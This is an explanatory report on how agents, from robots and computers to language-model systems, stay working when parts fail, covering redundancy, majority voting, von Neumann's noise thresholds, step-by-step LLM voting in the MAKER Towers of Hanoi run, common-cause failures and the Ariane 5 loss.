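# How an agent can keep working when its parts fail: redundancy, no single critical module, and continuous updating

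## Modules, faults and graceful degradation

Fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep working while some of its parts are broken. Engineers developed the idea for computers that must not stop, such as those that run railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. Any agent with parts faces the same problem, whether it is a delivery robot, a space probe, a program built around a language model or an animal. At some point it will have to act with a dead sensor, a corrupted memory or a component that returns nonsense.

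Three design traits come up repeatedly as ways to keep an agent working when its parts fail. The agent should have more than one way to do each job, depend on no single part, and act on fresh observations instead of one complete stored picture of its situation. How much these traits help depends on what counts as a part, what counts as a failure, and how one scores an agent that only partly works.

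### Agents and modules

An agent is anything that selects and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. For robots, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues (2004) define an autonomous system more concretely in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, as one that selects and executes its actions through planning, execution control (supervising a plan while it runs), and situation recognition or diagnosis. Such a system may also learn.

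In most purely theoretical models, an agent's parts can't fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the foundations of rational agency, points out that the standard models place the agent outside its environment and make it from a different, more powerful substance. Its example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reasoner that learns about its world and acts on it. Real agents are made of the same material as everything around them, so their parts wear out.

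A module is a part of an agent that has its own job, inputs and outputs, and can fail separately from the rest. The architecture is the arrangement of the modules: which ones exist, which feeds which, and which determines what the agent finally does. The boundaries between modules are partly a matter of convenience. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the field's standard taxonomy, treats every component as a system with components of its own, and stops subdividing where further structure is invisible or of no interest. A robot's designer can treat its camera as one module, while a repairer can treat the same camera as three (lens, chip and driver software).

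This report uses "agent" for the whole system, but Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, used it for the modules. His *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as any part or process of the mind simple enough to understand by itself, and an "agency" as an assembly of such parts.

### Fault, error, failure

In engineering, "fault", "error" and "failure" name successive stages of a breakdown, though people often use them interchangeably in ordinary speech. Lussier and colleagues define a failure as the event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that can cause a later failure, and a fault is the actual or presumed cause of the error.

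A hospital robot might carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward 40 metres down a corridor, measuring distance by counting the turns of one wheel. If a solder joint on the counter's cable cracks, the crack is a fault. The fault is dormant as long as the joint still conducts, and the robot works perfectly. The fault becomes active when the robot rolls over a door sill and the joint begins to open and close with the vibration, making the counter miss one turn in ten. The robot's stored position then lags further and further behind its true position, and that wrong number in memory is the error. People in the corridor can't yet see anything wrong. The failure occurs when the robot turns in at the next door, about four metres past the right one, and leaves the medicine in the wrong room.

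Separating the stages is useful because an error does not always become a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether it does depends on the system's structure, above all any redundancy in it, and on its behaviour, since the program may never use the wrong value or may overwrite it in time. If the robot passes a coded marker on the wall and uses it to reset its position, the error is gone before the robot reaches the door, although the joint is still cracked.

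A module's failure is an internal error in the larger system that contains it. When the counter puts out a wrong number, the counter has failed, but the robot as a whole has not yet failed. Fault tolerance consists in preventing a module's failure from causing the whole agent to fail.

Faults also differ in origin. Lussier and colleagues sort them into physical faults like the cracked joint, design faults like a bug in the navigation program, and interaction faults like a nurse typing in the wrong ward. The origin limits which remedies work. A spare counter helps if a joint cracks, but a spare copy of a buggy program has the same bug.

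### Fault tolerance and two kinds of robustness

Lussier and colleagues mention that the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, had collected seventeen definitions of robustness from different sciences. For robotics, they distinguish robustness from fault tolerance by where the problem originates. Fault tolerance is correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a malfunctioning sensor or a software fault. Robustness is correct service in adverse situations that come from an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in lighting. A robot therefore needs fault tolerance to cope with the cracked joint and robustness to cope with a bed parked across the corridor.

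They concede that the distinction is unclear for sensors. If low sun through a window washes out the camera image, one can blame the camera or the sun. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw Lussier's distinction under other names. They test agents built on language models for "fault robustness", meaning resilience when a tool times out or returns a malformed response, and separately for "environment robustness", where the tools work but someone has reordered the data fields or changed the date format. The distinction can be unclear for software agents too, since a web service that the agent calls can be counted as one of its modules or as part of its surroundings. When considering what happens if the service fails, it makes sense to count it as a module.

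The phrase "robust agent" has a third meaning on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. LessWrong's *Robust Agents* entry describes a decision-maker whose coherent values and decision procedures allow it to adapt to new circumstances. The idea goes back to *Being a Robust Agent* (Raemon, 2018), an essay addressed mainly to people. It lists choosing one's goals deliberately, understanding oneself in detail, being consistent, and dealing soundly with other agents. In a comment on the essay, Raemon explains that this robustness is about changing environments and coordination, and would be unnecessary in a world that never changed. This meaning doesn't cover component failure, so an AI with perfectly coherent values and a single planner could be a robust agent in this sense and still stop working if the planner crashed.

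### Silent modules and wrong ones

Two questions about a fault largely settle the remedy: how long it lasts, and what the module puts out in the meantime.

A transient fault goes away by itself. For example, a burst of radiation flips a bit in memory and the program computes one wrong value, but the hardware is undamaged. Trying again is often enough. The usual mechanism is rollback, in which the system periodically saves its state and returns to the last good copy when it detects an error. Lussier and colleagues note that rollback takes time and resources and is poorly suited to hard real-time deadlines. Rollback also doesn't undo a robot's physical movements, so a robot that was moving towards a staircase is still closer to it after its memory is restored. A permanent fault stays until someone repairs it, so retrying is useless. The agent has to move the job to another module, or give up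 that job and carry on with the others.

A faulty module can fall silent or keep producing wrong values. Silence is easy to detect with a watchdog timer, which quickly raises an alarm when an expected signal fails to arrive. RoboX, a mobile robot that Lussier and colleagues cite, has watchdogs on its critical functions. Wrong values are much harder to detect because they arrive on time and in the right format, so they don't trigger the watchdog. To catch them, the agent needs something to compare them with, which may be a fixed limit (RoboX also checks values against a maximum speed), a mathematical model of what the sensors should read, or a second source for the same quantity.

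These checks differ a lot in their ability to detect faults. Suppose the hospital robot's wheel counter drops one turn in ten. The speed calculated from it is 10 per cent too low but still plausible for a hospital robot, so no limit check will catch the error, and only an independent measurement of position can reveal it.

This is why designers like modules that stop when something is wrong with them. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-silent if, to an acceptable extent, silence is the only way it fails. Such a module replaces a wrong output with a missing one, which is easier to handle, but its fault detector can also fail. It can raise a false alarm and shut down a healthy module, or miss a fault and let a wrong value through. A milder approach is to attach a confidence estimate to each output. Rabanser and colleagues measure how closely AI agents' estimates match their results.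 An agent should succeed on 80 per cent of the tasks for which it gives 80 per cent confidence. The rest of the system can then use the estimates to discount doubtful outputs, but inaccurate estimates make things worse because they lend weight to wrong answers.

### Why a chain is fragile

The traditional robot architecture is a pipeline, which AI textbooks shorten to sense, model, plan, act. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, described how builders typically divided up the work:

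1. Sensing reads the cameras, sonars and wheel counters.
2. Mapping turns the readings into an internal description of the world.
3. Planning searches that description for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
4. Task execution works through the sequence.
5. Motor control drives the wheels.

Information passes through a chain of modules, each working on the output of the one before it, and leaves as movement. Brooks remarked that builders need some version of every module before the robot can run. For the same reason, the robot stops working if any one module fails.

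The arithmetic is that of components in series. If module *i* works throughout a mission with probability rᵢ, and the modules fail independently, the whole chain works with probability

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If a robot depends on a chain of five modules, each with a reliability of 0.95, its overall reliability is R = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so it fails on more than one mission in five. With ten such modules, R drops to 0.60. For the five-module chain to reach 0.95, each module needs a reliability of about 0.99.

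Independence is a strong assumption, but in a chain not much hangs on it. Whatever the dependence between the modules, the probability that all five work can't fall below 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75, and it can't exceed 0.95, which it reaches only if all five always fail together. (For redundant parts the assumption matters enormously.)

The formula also treats every breakdown alike, so it understates the danger of a module that keeps running but produces wrong output. Suppose the mapping module leaves a wall off the map. The planner then computes the shortest path on that map, which goes through the wall, and the execution and motor modules carry it out. The other four modules have worked correctly, but the robot is worse off than if the mapping module had crashed and the robot had stayed still.

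A pipeline can still be a reasonable design. If each of five modules works with probability 0.9999, the whole chain works with probability 0.9995, and a designer might prefer it because it is easy to understand and test. Connecting modules in series becomes a serious problem when they are unreliable or when there are very many of them.

### Scoring a damaged agent

Graceful degradation means that performance falls step by step as parts fail, instead of all at once. Avižienis and colleagues describe a partial failure as one that leaves the system in a degraded mode, such as slow, limited or emergency service. The pipeline robot cannot continue without a planner, but the hospital robot enters a degraded mode when it loses its camera, moving at a quarter of its speed and feeling its way with a bumper.

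To compare designs one needs a number. Let P(S) be the agent's performance when it has lost the set of modules S, on a scale where the undamaged agent scores 1. This function contains everything about how the agent takes damage, but it has one value for every possible combination of losses, and there are two natural ways to boil it down:

- The average over likely faults is A = Σ Pr(S) · P(S), which weights each combination of losses by its probability.
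- The worst case over any *k* faults is W(k) = the smallest P(S) among all sets S of at most *k* modules.

The two can rank designs differently. Suppose two agents have five modules each. Design A has one central coordinator and four helpers it can nearly do without. Design B spreads the work evenly, so losing any one module does the same moderate harm. The figures are invented to illustrate a common pattern.

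| Module lost | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The coordinator (in B, any one module) | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| One of the other four | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average over one loss, all five equally likely | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Worst case over one loss | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Design A does better on average but much worse in the worst case. Making the coordinator less likely to fail improves only the average. A has the better average as long as the coordinator accounts for less than about 26 per cent of the faults, but its worst case remains zero however rare coordinator faults become.

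Whether to judge by the average or the worst case depends on the stakes. A hospital with thirty robots and a porter who can fetch a stranded one should probably use the average. The builders of a single space probe should use the worst case, as should anyone who expects an attack, since an attacker will aim for the coordinator. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, accordingly lists resistance to engineered attacks separately from resistance to infrastructure failures.

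Current tests of AI agents mostly measure average performance. Rabanser and colleagues run a set of tasks normally, run it again while injecting tool timeouts and error responses, and divide the second accuracy by the first, with a cap at 1. This ratio isolates the effect of the faults but can mislead on its own. An agent that drops from 40 to 38 per cent scores 0.95, higher than the 0.85 of an agent that drops from 80 to 68 per cent, even though the second completes far more tasks under faults. They also keep safety out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would score very well on it. P(S) has the same problem. A robot that halts in the corridor and a robot that drives down the stairs both fail to deliver the medicine, and a scale that gives both zero leaves out the difference in safety,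 which people care about most.

The worst case is also impractical to find by exhaustive testing. An agent with 20 modules has 20 possible single losses, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and each failed module might fall silent or output any of countless wrong values. In practice, people work out W(k) by reasoning about the architecture, for instance by noticing that every path from sensors to motors runs through one module.

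### Three traits that are supposed to help

In *Robustness and Recovery*, section 18.9 of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky asked how brains keep working well after injuries that kill great numbers of cells, when most machines stop if their parts break. Brains also keep working while they alter themselves, since a mind can't shut down to make changes. As possible explanations, he considered duplicate parts, self-repair, functions spread over many places, and learning that accumulates several methods for one goal. He thought self-repair could explain little because brain cells rarely regenerate.

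In the same year, Brooks required robots to tolerate both faults and changes in their surroundings. When some sensors fail, the robot should rely on the others. When the environment changes drastically, it should still manage "some modicum of sensible behavior". Ideally, it should also keep working when its processors have faults. Brooks added that earlier builders had done something about the loss of sensors, but little to protect a robot's behaviour or its processor.

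Redundancy means having more than one way to do each job. The extra ways can be identical copies or different procedures with the same result. Robots often detect obstacles with a camera, a laser and a bumper at once. Brooks cites a report that pigeons have more than four independent senses of orientation, and that the one that tends to dominate depends on conditions. The hospital robot has redundant position sensing if it can find its position with either its wheel counter or the markers on the wall.

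Having no indispensable module is a separate requirement, and redundancy in most places does not meet it. A robot with three of every sensor but only one planner still has W(1) = 0, because the planner is a single point of failure. Such points are hard to eliminate because redundancy tends to create new ones. When the wheel counter and the wall marker give conflicting readings, another module has to choose between them. Brooks's answer was to stack complete control systems in layers, so that the simple ones keep running when a more sophisticated one produces nothing in time.

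Continuous updating limits how long an error lasts. An agent that builds a full model of its situation, makes a plan and then executes it carries any mistake in the model through to the end, whereas one that works out its state and next action afresh at short intervals can correct the mistake sooner. Brooks wanted his robot to recalibrate itself at all times, so he left out every explicit calibration step to force it to do so. With a counter that misses one turn in ten and no other information, the hospital robot is four metres out after 40 metres. With a wall marker every ten metres, it is never more than about one metre out, and it finds the right door even with the joint still cracked. But if the marker reader starts to confuse one marker with another, each new observation can replace a roughly correct position with a badly wrong one.

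## Duplicate modules and majority voting

The simplest form of redundancy is to install several identical copies of a module, so that if one breaks, the others can still do the job. The builder doesn't have to redesign the module. How much duplication helps depends on how many copies there are, how good each one is, and how the agent chooses between them.

### Ten copies of everything

In *Robustness and Recovery*, Minsky argued for duplication with a short calculation. Suppose a machine has ten duplicate modules for every function, in different places, and an accident destroys half of all its modules. A given function is lost only if all ten of its copies were in the destroyed half. The probability of that is the same as the probability of ten tossed coins all coming up tails, (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

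This is the risk to one function chosen in advance. With 1,000 functions, the chance that all of them survive is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.38, so the machine has about a 62 per cent chance of losing at least one. A machine that needs every function would therefore stop working more often than not, but one that can do without any single function is hardly affected, since on average it loses only about one of the 1,000.

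Relatively few extra copies fix this. Each one halves the risk to every function, so seventeen copies bring the chance of losing any of the 1,000 functions below 1 per cent. The number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions.

The calculation assumes that the accident damages each copy independently, which is why Minsky put them in different places. It also assumes that one surviving copy is enough, which is true if the failed copies produce no output. But if a robot has ten wheel counters and five of them keep reporting wrong distances, it has no obvious way to tell which readings are right.

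### Spares and voters

Designers can use duplicate modules in two ways. One is to keep a spare idle until the agent detects a fault in the active module and switches over. The other is to run all the copies at once and have a voter pass on the value that most of them give. Voting masks a fault, meaning that it keeps the wrong value from reaching the rest of the agent, without anyone first having to identify the faulty module.

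A spare is only as good as the fault detector. Let R be the reliability of each module and c the probability that the agent notices a failure and switches. If false alarms do no harm, a module with one spare works with probability

R + c × R × (1 − R)

If each module has reliability R = 0.9, a module with one spare has reliability 0.99 when the detector catches every failure. Reliability drops to 0.972 if the detector misses one failure in five, and the spare is useless if the detector catches none.

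Brooker, in *When Redundancy Actually Helps*, draws a similar lesson from running large storage systems at Amazon, where one service took more than two days to recover from a disruption in 2011. He lists four conditions for redundancy to improve availability. One is that the system must reliably detect which components are healthy. In a partial failure, different parts of a network often have conflicting information about this, and the system may switch to the broken side. The other conditions are that the added complexity must not reduce availability more than the redundancy increases it, that the system can run in a degraded mode, and that it can return to full redundancy afterwards.

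Switching also takes time. In an account of the Space Shuttle's computers, Sklaroff mentions a standby computer that needed up to 2.75 seconds to take over. A hospital robot moving at one metre a second could travel almost three metres in that time with nothing controlling it. Copies that are already running avoid this gap. The Shuttle's designers had to use standard computers, so they compared data at the machines' normal interfaces instead of building special checking circuits inside them.

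### Two out of three

The smallest number of copies that can outvote a faulty one is three. Engineers call this arrangement triple modular redundancy. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out its reliability for computers that nobody could repair during operation. Assume for now that the voter never fails and that the three modules fail independently. The triple works in two cases:

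- All three modules work, with probability R³.
- Exactly two work, with probability 3R²(1 − R), since any one of the three can be the broken one.

Adding these gives

R₃ = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

With R = 0.9, R₃ = 2.430 − 1.458 = 0.972, so triplication cuts the failure probability from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. A single spare achieved the same with a detector that catches 80 per cent of failures, so a designer with a better detector is better off adding one spare than two extra voting modules.

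With R = 0.4, R₃ = 0.480 − 0.128 = 0.352, so the triple is worse than a single module. The difference R₃ − R equals R(1 − R)(2R − 1), which is positive only when R is above one half. Below that, the majority is usually wrong and outvotes the occasional module that is right. Voting reduces the failure rate by the largest factor when the modules are already reliable. If each module fails one time in a thousand, the triple fails about three times in a million.

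Reliability also depends on how long the mission lasts. If a module fails at a constant rate, its chance of surviving to time t is e^(−t/T), where T is its mean lifetime. This chance falls below one half at about 0.69T, and from then on three modules are less reliable than one. The triple is much less likely than a single module to fail early, but its mean lifetime is only five-sixths as long, because once one module has failed, the loss of either of the remaining modules destroys the majority.

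For the same reason, masking a fault can be dangerous when nobody is told about it. According to NASA's description of the Saturn V rocket's guidance computer, which used triple voting, a fault hidden before launch would have left the voted part less reliable than a single unit. If each module has a reliability of R = 0.9, the probability that both remaining modules survive is only 0.81. The engineers therefore added a disagreement detector, which alerted the ground equipment whenever a voter's inputs differed.

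### How often to vote, and who votes

Lyons and Vanderkulk wanted a computer to run for as long as its own mean lifetime with a reliability of 0.95. A single computer has a 0.37 chance of lasting that long. Three complete computers with one vote at the end do worse, at 0.31, because majority voting lowers reliability when each copy's reliability is below one half. Their solution was to divide the computer into 60 equally reliable modules, triplicate each module, and vote after each one. Each module then has a reliability of about 0.98, each triple is better than 0.999, and the 60 triples together reach 0.95. Apart from the additional voters, this takes no more hardware than three complete computers. Frequent voting helps because the machine now fails only if two copies of the same module break.

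So far the voter has been perfect. Give a single voter reliability V, and the triple's reliability becomes

V × (3R² − 2R³)

If R = V = 0.99, this is 0.99 × 0.9997 = 0.9897, slightly worse than the 0.99 of one module without a voter. The extra modules prevent almost all system failures caused by a faulty module, but the system still fails whenever the voter does. Triplication with one voter is worthwhile only if the voter is more reliable than the module it protects. This is often feasible because comparing three numbers is much simpler than computing one, but the requirement limits how finely one can divide the machine.

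Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated the voters too. Each voter feeds one of the three copies of the next module, so a broken voter has the same effect as a broken module, and the next vote masks it. Adding voters increases reliability only up to a point. Beyond that, reliability falls, and it tends to zero as the number of voters grows without limit. With voters of reliability 0.999, they found that the best design had about 1,000 modules, each about as likely to fail as the voting circuits in front of it. It reached a reliability of 0.988 with roughly six times the hardware of the original computer. A reliability of 0.95 required 67 modules and only 3.2 times the hardware.

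### Von Neumann's bundles of wires

If a machine delivers its answer on one wire, the answer can't be more reliable than the last component before that wire. The mathematician John von Neumann made this point in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which he gave as lectures in 1952 and published in 1956. His solution was to replace each wire with a bundle of wires.

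He considered transient errors in machines built from gates, tiny components that turn a few yes-or-no signals into one. Every gate, including those that do the voting, gives the wrong output with probability ε each time it operates. Suppose three signals are each wrong with probability η, independently, and enter a majority gate. The majority of the inputs is wrong with probability M = 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate errs:

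η′ = (1 − ε)M + ε(1 − M) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Applying this repeatedly shows how a signal changes as it passes through many layers of voting. In both cases in the table, the signals start out wrong 20 per cent of the time.

| Layers of voting | Signal error, gates err 5% of the time | Signal error, gates err 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 14.4% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 30.2% |
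| 3 | 7.5% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 35.4% |
| Very many | 5.9% | 50.0% |

If a gate's error rate ε is below 1/6, or about 16.7 per cent, voting removes more error than it adds, until the signal's error rate is only slightly higher than a single gate's. Above that threshold, the signal ends up as random as a coin toss, a condition von Neumann called "total irrelevance".

Plain triplication is impractical for machines that perform long chains of operations, because each additional step in the longest chain triples the number of parts. Von Neumann calculated that a machine with a 160-step chain would need more parts than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

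Multiplexing avoids this growth. Every signal travels on a bundle of N wires, and the bundle means "yes" if nearly all its wires are on and "no" if nearly all are off. A few wrong wires don't matter. Each operation has two stages:

1. In the executive stage, N gates work side by side, each taking one wire from every input bundle. This does the required logic but can worsen the errors. If two bundles with 5 per cent of their wires wrong outvote a third, about 10 per cent of the output wires may be wrong.
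2. In the restoring stage, the machine splits each wire into three, shuffles the wires, and sends them in threes through N majority gates. If the gates make no errors of their own, a bundle with 10 per cent of its wires wrong comes out with about 2.8 per cent wrong.

The shuffle is essential because the three branches of one wire always carry the same value. Without it, a majority gate could receive the same error three times and pass it on.

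The vote on a bundle is now spread over N gates, so no single gate determines the result, but the bundles must be large. Von Neumann did the full calculation for machines built from a two-input gate that outputs "no" only when both inputs are "yes". He required at least 93 per cent of a bundle's wires to agree. If each gate errs 0.5 per cent of the time, a multiplexed operation fails about 3 per cent of the time with 1,000 wires per bundle, but only a few times in ten billion with 10,000. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Bundles 25 per cent larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable, but he considered either size impractical with the technology of the time.

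### The noise level that voting can't beat

Von Neumann's design with two-input gates fails once the gates err more than 1.07 per cent of the time, no matter how large the bundles are. Later mathematicians asked whether a cleverer design could tolerate more. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, gives the history and settles the two-input case for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one place. If gates fail independently, the exact limits are:

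- 8.856 per cent for gates with two inputs, which Unger proved.
- 1/6 for gates with three inputs, which Hajek and Weller proved, confirming von Neumann's figure.
- ½ − 2^(k−2) / (k × C) for any odd number of inputs k, where C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 items from k − 1. Evans and Schulman proved this formula, which gives about 23 per cent for five inputs.

When gate noise is below the limit, every function has a formula that computes it with an error probability safely under one half. At or above the limit, some functions have no such formula, however many gates the designer adds. *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010), a physics paper, describes the limit as a phase transition. A network of majority gates can carry one bit through any number of layers when the noise is below the limit, but loses the bit when the noise is above it. The proven upper bound on the limit is looser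 for general circuits, where one gate can feed several others. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) puts that bound at about 21 per cent for three-input gates.

These are limits in principle, and a machine close to them would be enormous. They also depend on the assumption that every component has the same constant error rate, regardless of its inputs and history, which von Neumann called unrealistic. He was thinking about the brain as well as computers. According to the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, von Neumann was unhappy that his scheme required better neurons than he could expect real brains to have.

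The limits also apply to signals with two values, where any two wrong signals agree. With more possible values, wrong answers can differ. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) shows that voting can then remove more noise, since the right answer needs more votes than any other answer but not a majority. If the errors of the module with R = 0.4 are spread equally over six wrong answers, and the voter picks at random when all three copies disagree, the triple is right 47 per cent of the time instead of 35, so voting now helps.

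### A million steps by vote

Language models are modules of this kind, with many possible outputs and a persistent error rate. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare them to the unreliable components from which Qian Xuesen sought to build reliable systems in *Engineering Cybernetics*. When an agent uses a language model for a long task, its steps form a chain, each building on the last. If it gets one step in a thousand wrong and can't recover, its chance of completing a million steps is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰.

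*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applies step-by-step voting to this problem. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position.

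For each step, MAKER keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other. An easy step therefore stops after k calls, while a disputed one gets more. If each call is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong calls agree on the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this probability to the power s gives the probability of getting all s steps right. Each extra vote of margin multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − p)/p, so the margin needed grows only with the logarithm of s, just as the number of Minsky's copies grew with the logarithm of the number of functions. With p = 0.99 and a target of 95 per cent for the whole task, the margin k must be 3 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 6 for a billion. The total number of calls grows in proportion to s × ln s.

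The number of calls is much more sensitive to p. A million steps take about four calls each at p = 0.99, but at p = 0.6 they need a margin of 42 votes and about 210 calls each. At p = 0.5, no number of votes is enough in this worst case.

The team used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and set k = 3. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps took at most three rounds of voting, though one took 18. In the earlier tests that made the puzzle a benchmark, leading models working alone succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves.

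### Small steps with comparable answers

MAKER needs small steps because votes count only when they match. If p = 0.99 for one move and a call has to produce 100 moves, the whole answer is right only 37 per cent of the time. For 1,000 moves, only about one answer in 23,000 is right, and the system would need a vast number of samples before two correct ones agreed. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. Lyons and Vanderkulk divided their computer into 60 modules for a similar reason, so that votes took place before errors could accumulate.

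Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare. A move and a disk position each have one correct form, so a few lines of code can tell whether two answers are the same. Two paragraphs of advice would rarely match word for word, and deciding whether they mean the same thing would take another fallible module. Because the correct answer to every step of the puzzle was known, the team could also measure p on a sample of steps and choose k before paying for the full run.

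The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether models can carry out a given plan without error. They acknowledge that a short conventional program solves the puzzle perfectly, so the run is evidence about error correction and not about problem-solving ability. They say the main open question is whether important tasks can be broken into steps this small. Their early attempts to have models break down a task themselves, using multiplication of large numbers, were promising but preliminary.

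MAKER also discarded suspicious answers before the vote, rejecting any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text). The error rate rose to around 10 per cent beyond about 700 tokens, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter answers. The filter makes the module closer to fail-silent by replacing a probably wrong vote with a missing one. It mattered most for steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, one or two such steps would be expected in the whole run, but there were many more without strict filtering.

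This makes two assumptions in a follow-up, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), look optimistic. The paper proposes the same combination of small steps and voting for business software. It assumes that wrong answers are diverse, so they rarely reinforce each other, and that calls with different random seeds err independently. But a new seed only changes which answer the model samples, so the model's training and any systematic errors it makes on the step stay the same.

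*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits MAKER into a general theory of agents that cross-check each other. In this theory, enough checking brings the error of even a long chain close to zero. The paper describes the match as only structural, because MAKER relies on repeated random samples, while the theory uses checks that settle a claim with certainty. The theory also leaves out ordinary debate between models, in which a model can confidently state something wrong.

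*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (September 2026) gave the method a harder test. Language models computed MD5, a standard procedure that turns a message into a short fingerprint, through 196 dependent calls. One model, the driver, kept track of the computation. For each operation, it called separate copies of the same model, which had no memory of earlier steps, and took the majority of three samples, with another round if they tied. Together, the driver and the copies computed the fingerprint without an exact calculator supplying any values. However, only the operations went to a vote, so the whole computation still depended on a single module, the driver.

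The samples also tended to make the same mistake. MD5 keeps its numbers within a fixed range by subtracting multiples of 2³². The model would add correctly but then subtract the wrong multiple, for instance subtracting 2³² once instead of twice. If two samples make this mistake, they produce the same wrong number, and that number wins the vote.

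## When copies fail together

Voting removes errors that the copies make separately, but lets through any error that most of them share, as happened with the MD5 subtractions.

The argument for duplication rests on three premises:

- Each copy usually works.
- The copies fail independently, so the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely.
- The arbiter reliably picks the output of a working copy.

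If the modules and the voter are reliable and fail independently, the agent loses a function only when several unlikely events coincide, and multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of that happening. A designer can measure how reliable a module or a voter is by testing it on its own. Independence is harder to check because it concerns how the other parts behave once one has failed, and such failures are rare.

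It is often reasonable to assume that parts that wear out will fail independently. Solder joints on two cables, for example, will probably crack at different times. But copies can share a power supply, a design, a batch of bad components or a hot equipment bay, any of which can make them fail together.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several modules fail. Suppose the hospital robot has three counters on the same wheel. If the wheel slips on a wet floor, all three give the same wrong distance, and the voter passes it on.

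Reliability engineers often allow for this with a single number, the beta factor. If a module fails with probability q, then β is the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause, which takes out all the copies at once. The shared part of the failure probability is βq, and the separate part is (1 − β)q. A voting triple fails if the shared cause strikes or if at least two copies fail separately. For small q, this gives

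Q₃ ≈ βq + 3 × [(1 − β)q]²

With q = 0.01 and a tenth of failures shared, Q₃ ≈ 0.001 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0012. If the copies were independent, it would be only 0.0003. Adding more copies hardly helps:

| Copies voting | Failure probability if independent | Failure probability if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.0010 |

The failure probability can't fall below βq however many copies there are, so duplication can reduce it by a factor of at most 1/β. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the failure probability of three copies to about 0.0008, which is less than that of seven copies with β = 0.1. Giving three counters separate batteries may therefore reduce failures more than adding four counters on the same battery.

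### Ariane 5 flight 501

For a design fault in identical copies, β can be close to 1. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Inquiry Board's report, traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside as a spare, which the main computer was supposed to switch to if the active unit failed.

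The rocket was lost in four steps:

1. In both units, a routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight, and the number was too large.
2. The conversion raised an exception, the software's signal that an operation has gone wrong. The spare unit shut down its processor, as the specification required after any exception.
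3. The active unit shut down for the same reason in the next data cycle, which lasted 72 milliseconds. The main computer had no working unit to switch to.
4. The active unit put out a diagnostic pattern, and the main computer interpreted it as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

The routine aligned the unit before lift-off and had no use in flight, but it kept running because of a requirement for restarting Ariane 4 countdowns. The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this exception but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They left the horizontal velocity variable unprotected because they believed its value couldn't get too large. No one tested the units on Ariane 5's trajectory.

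According to the Board, both units were still healthy when they shut down. Shutting down after an exception makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault, because the spare is probably fine, but not if the cause is a bug that the spare also has. A third identical unit would have shut down too. The Board suggested that the units could instead have continued to supply their best estimates.

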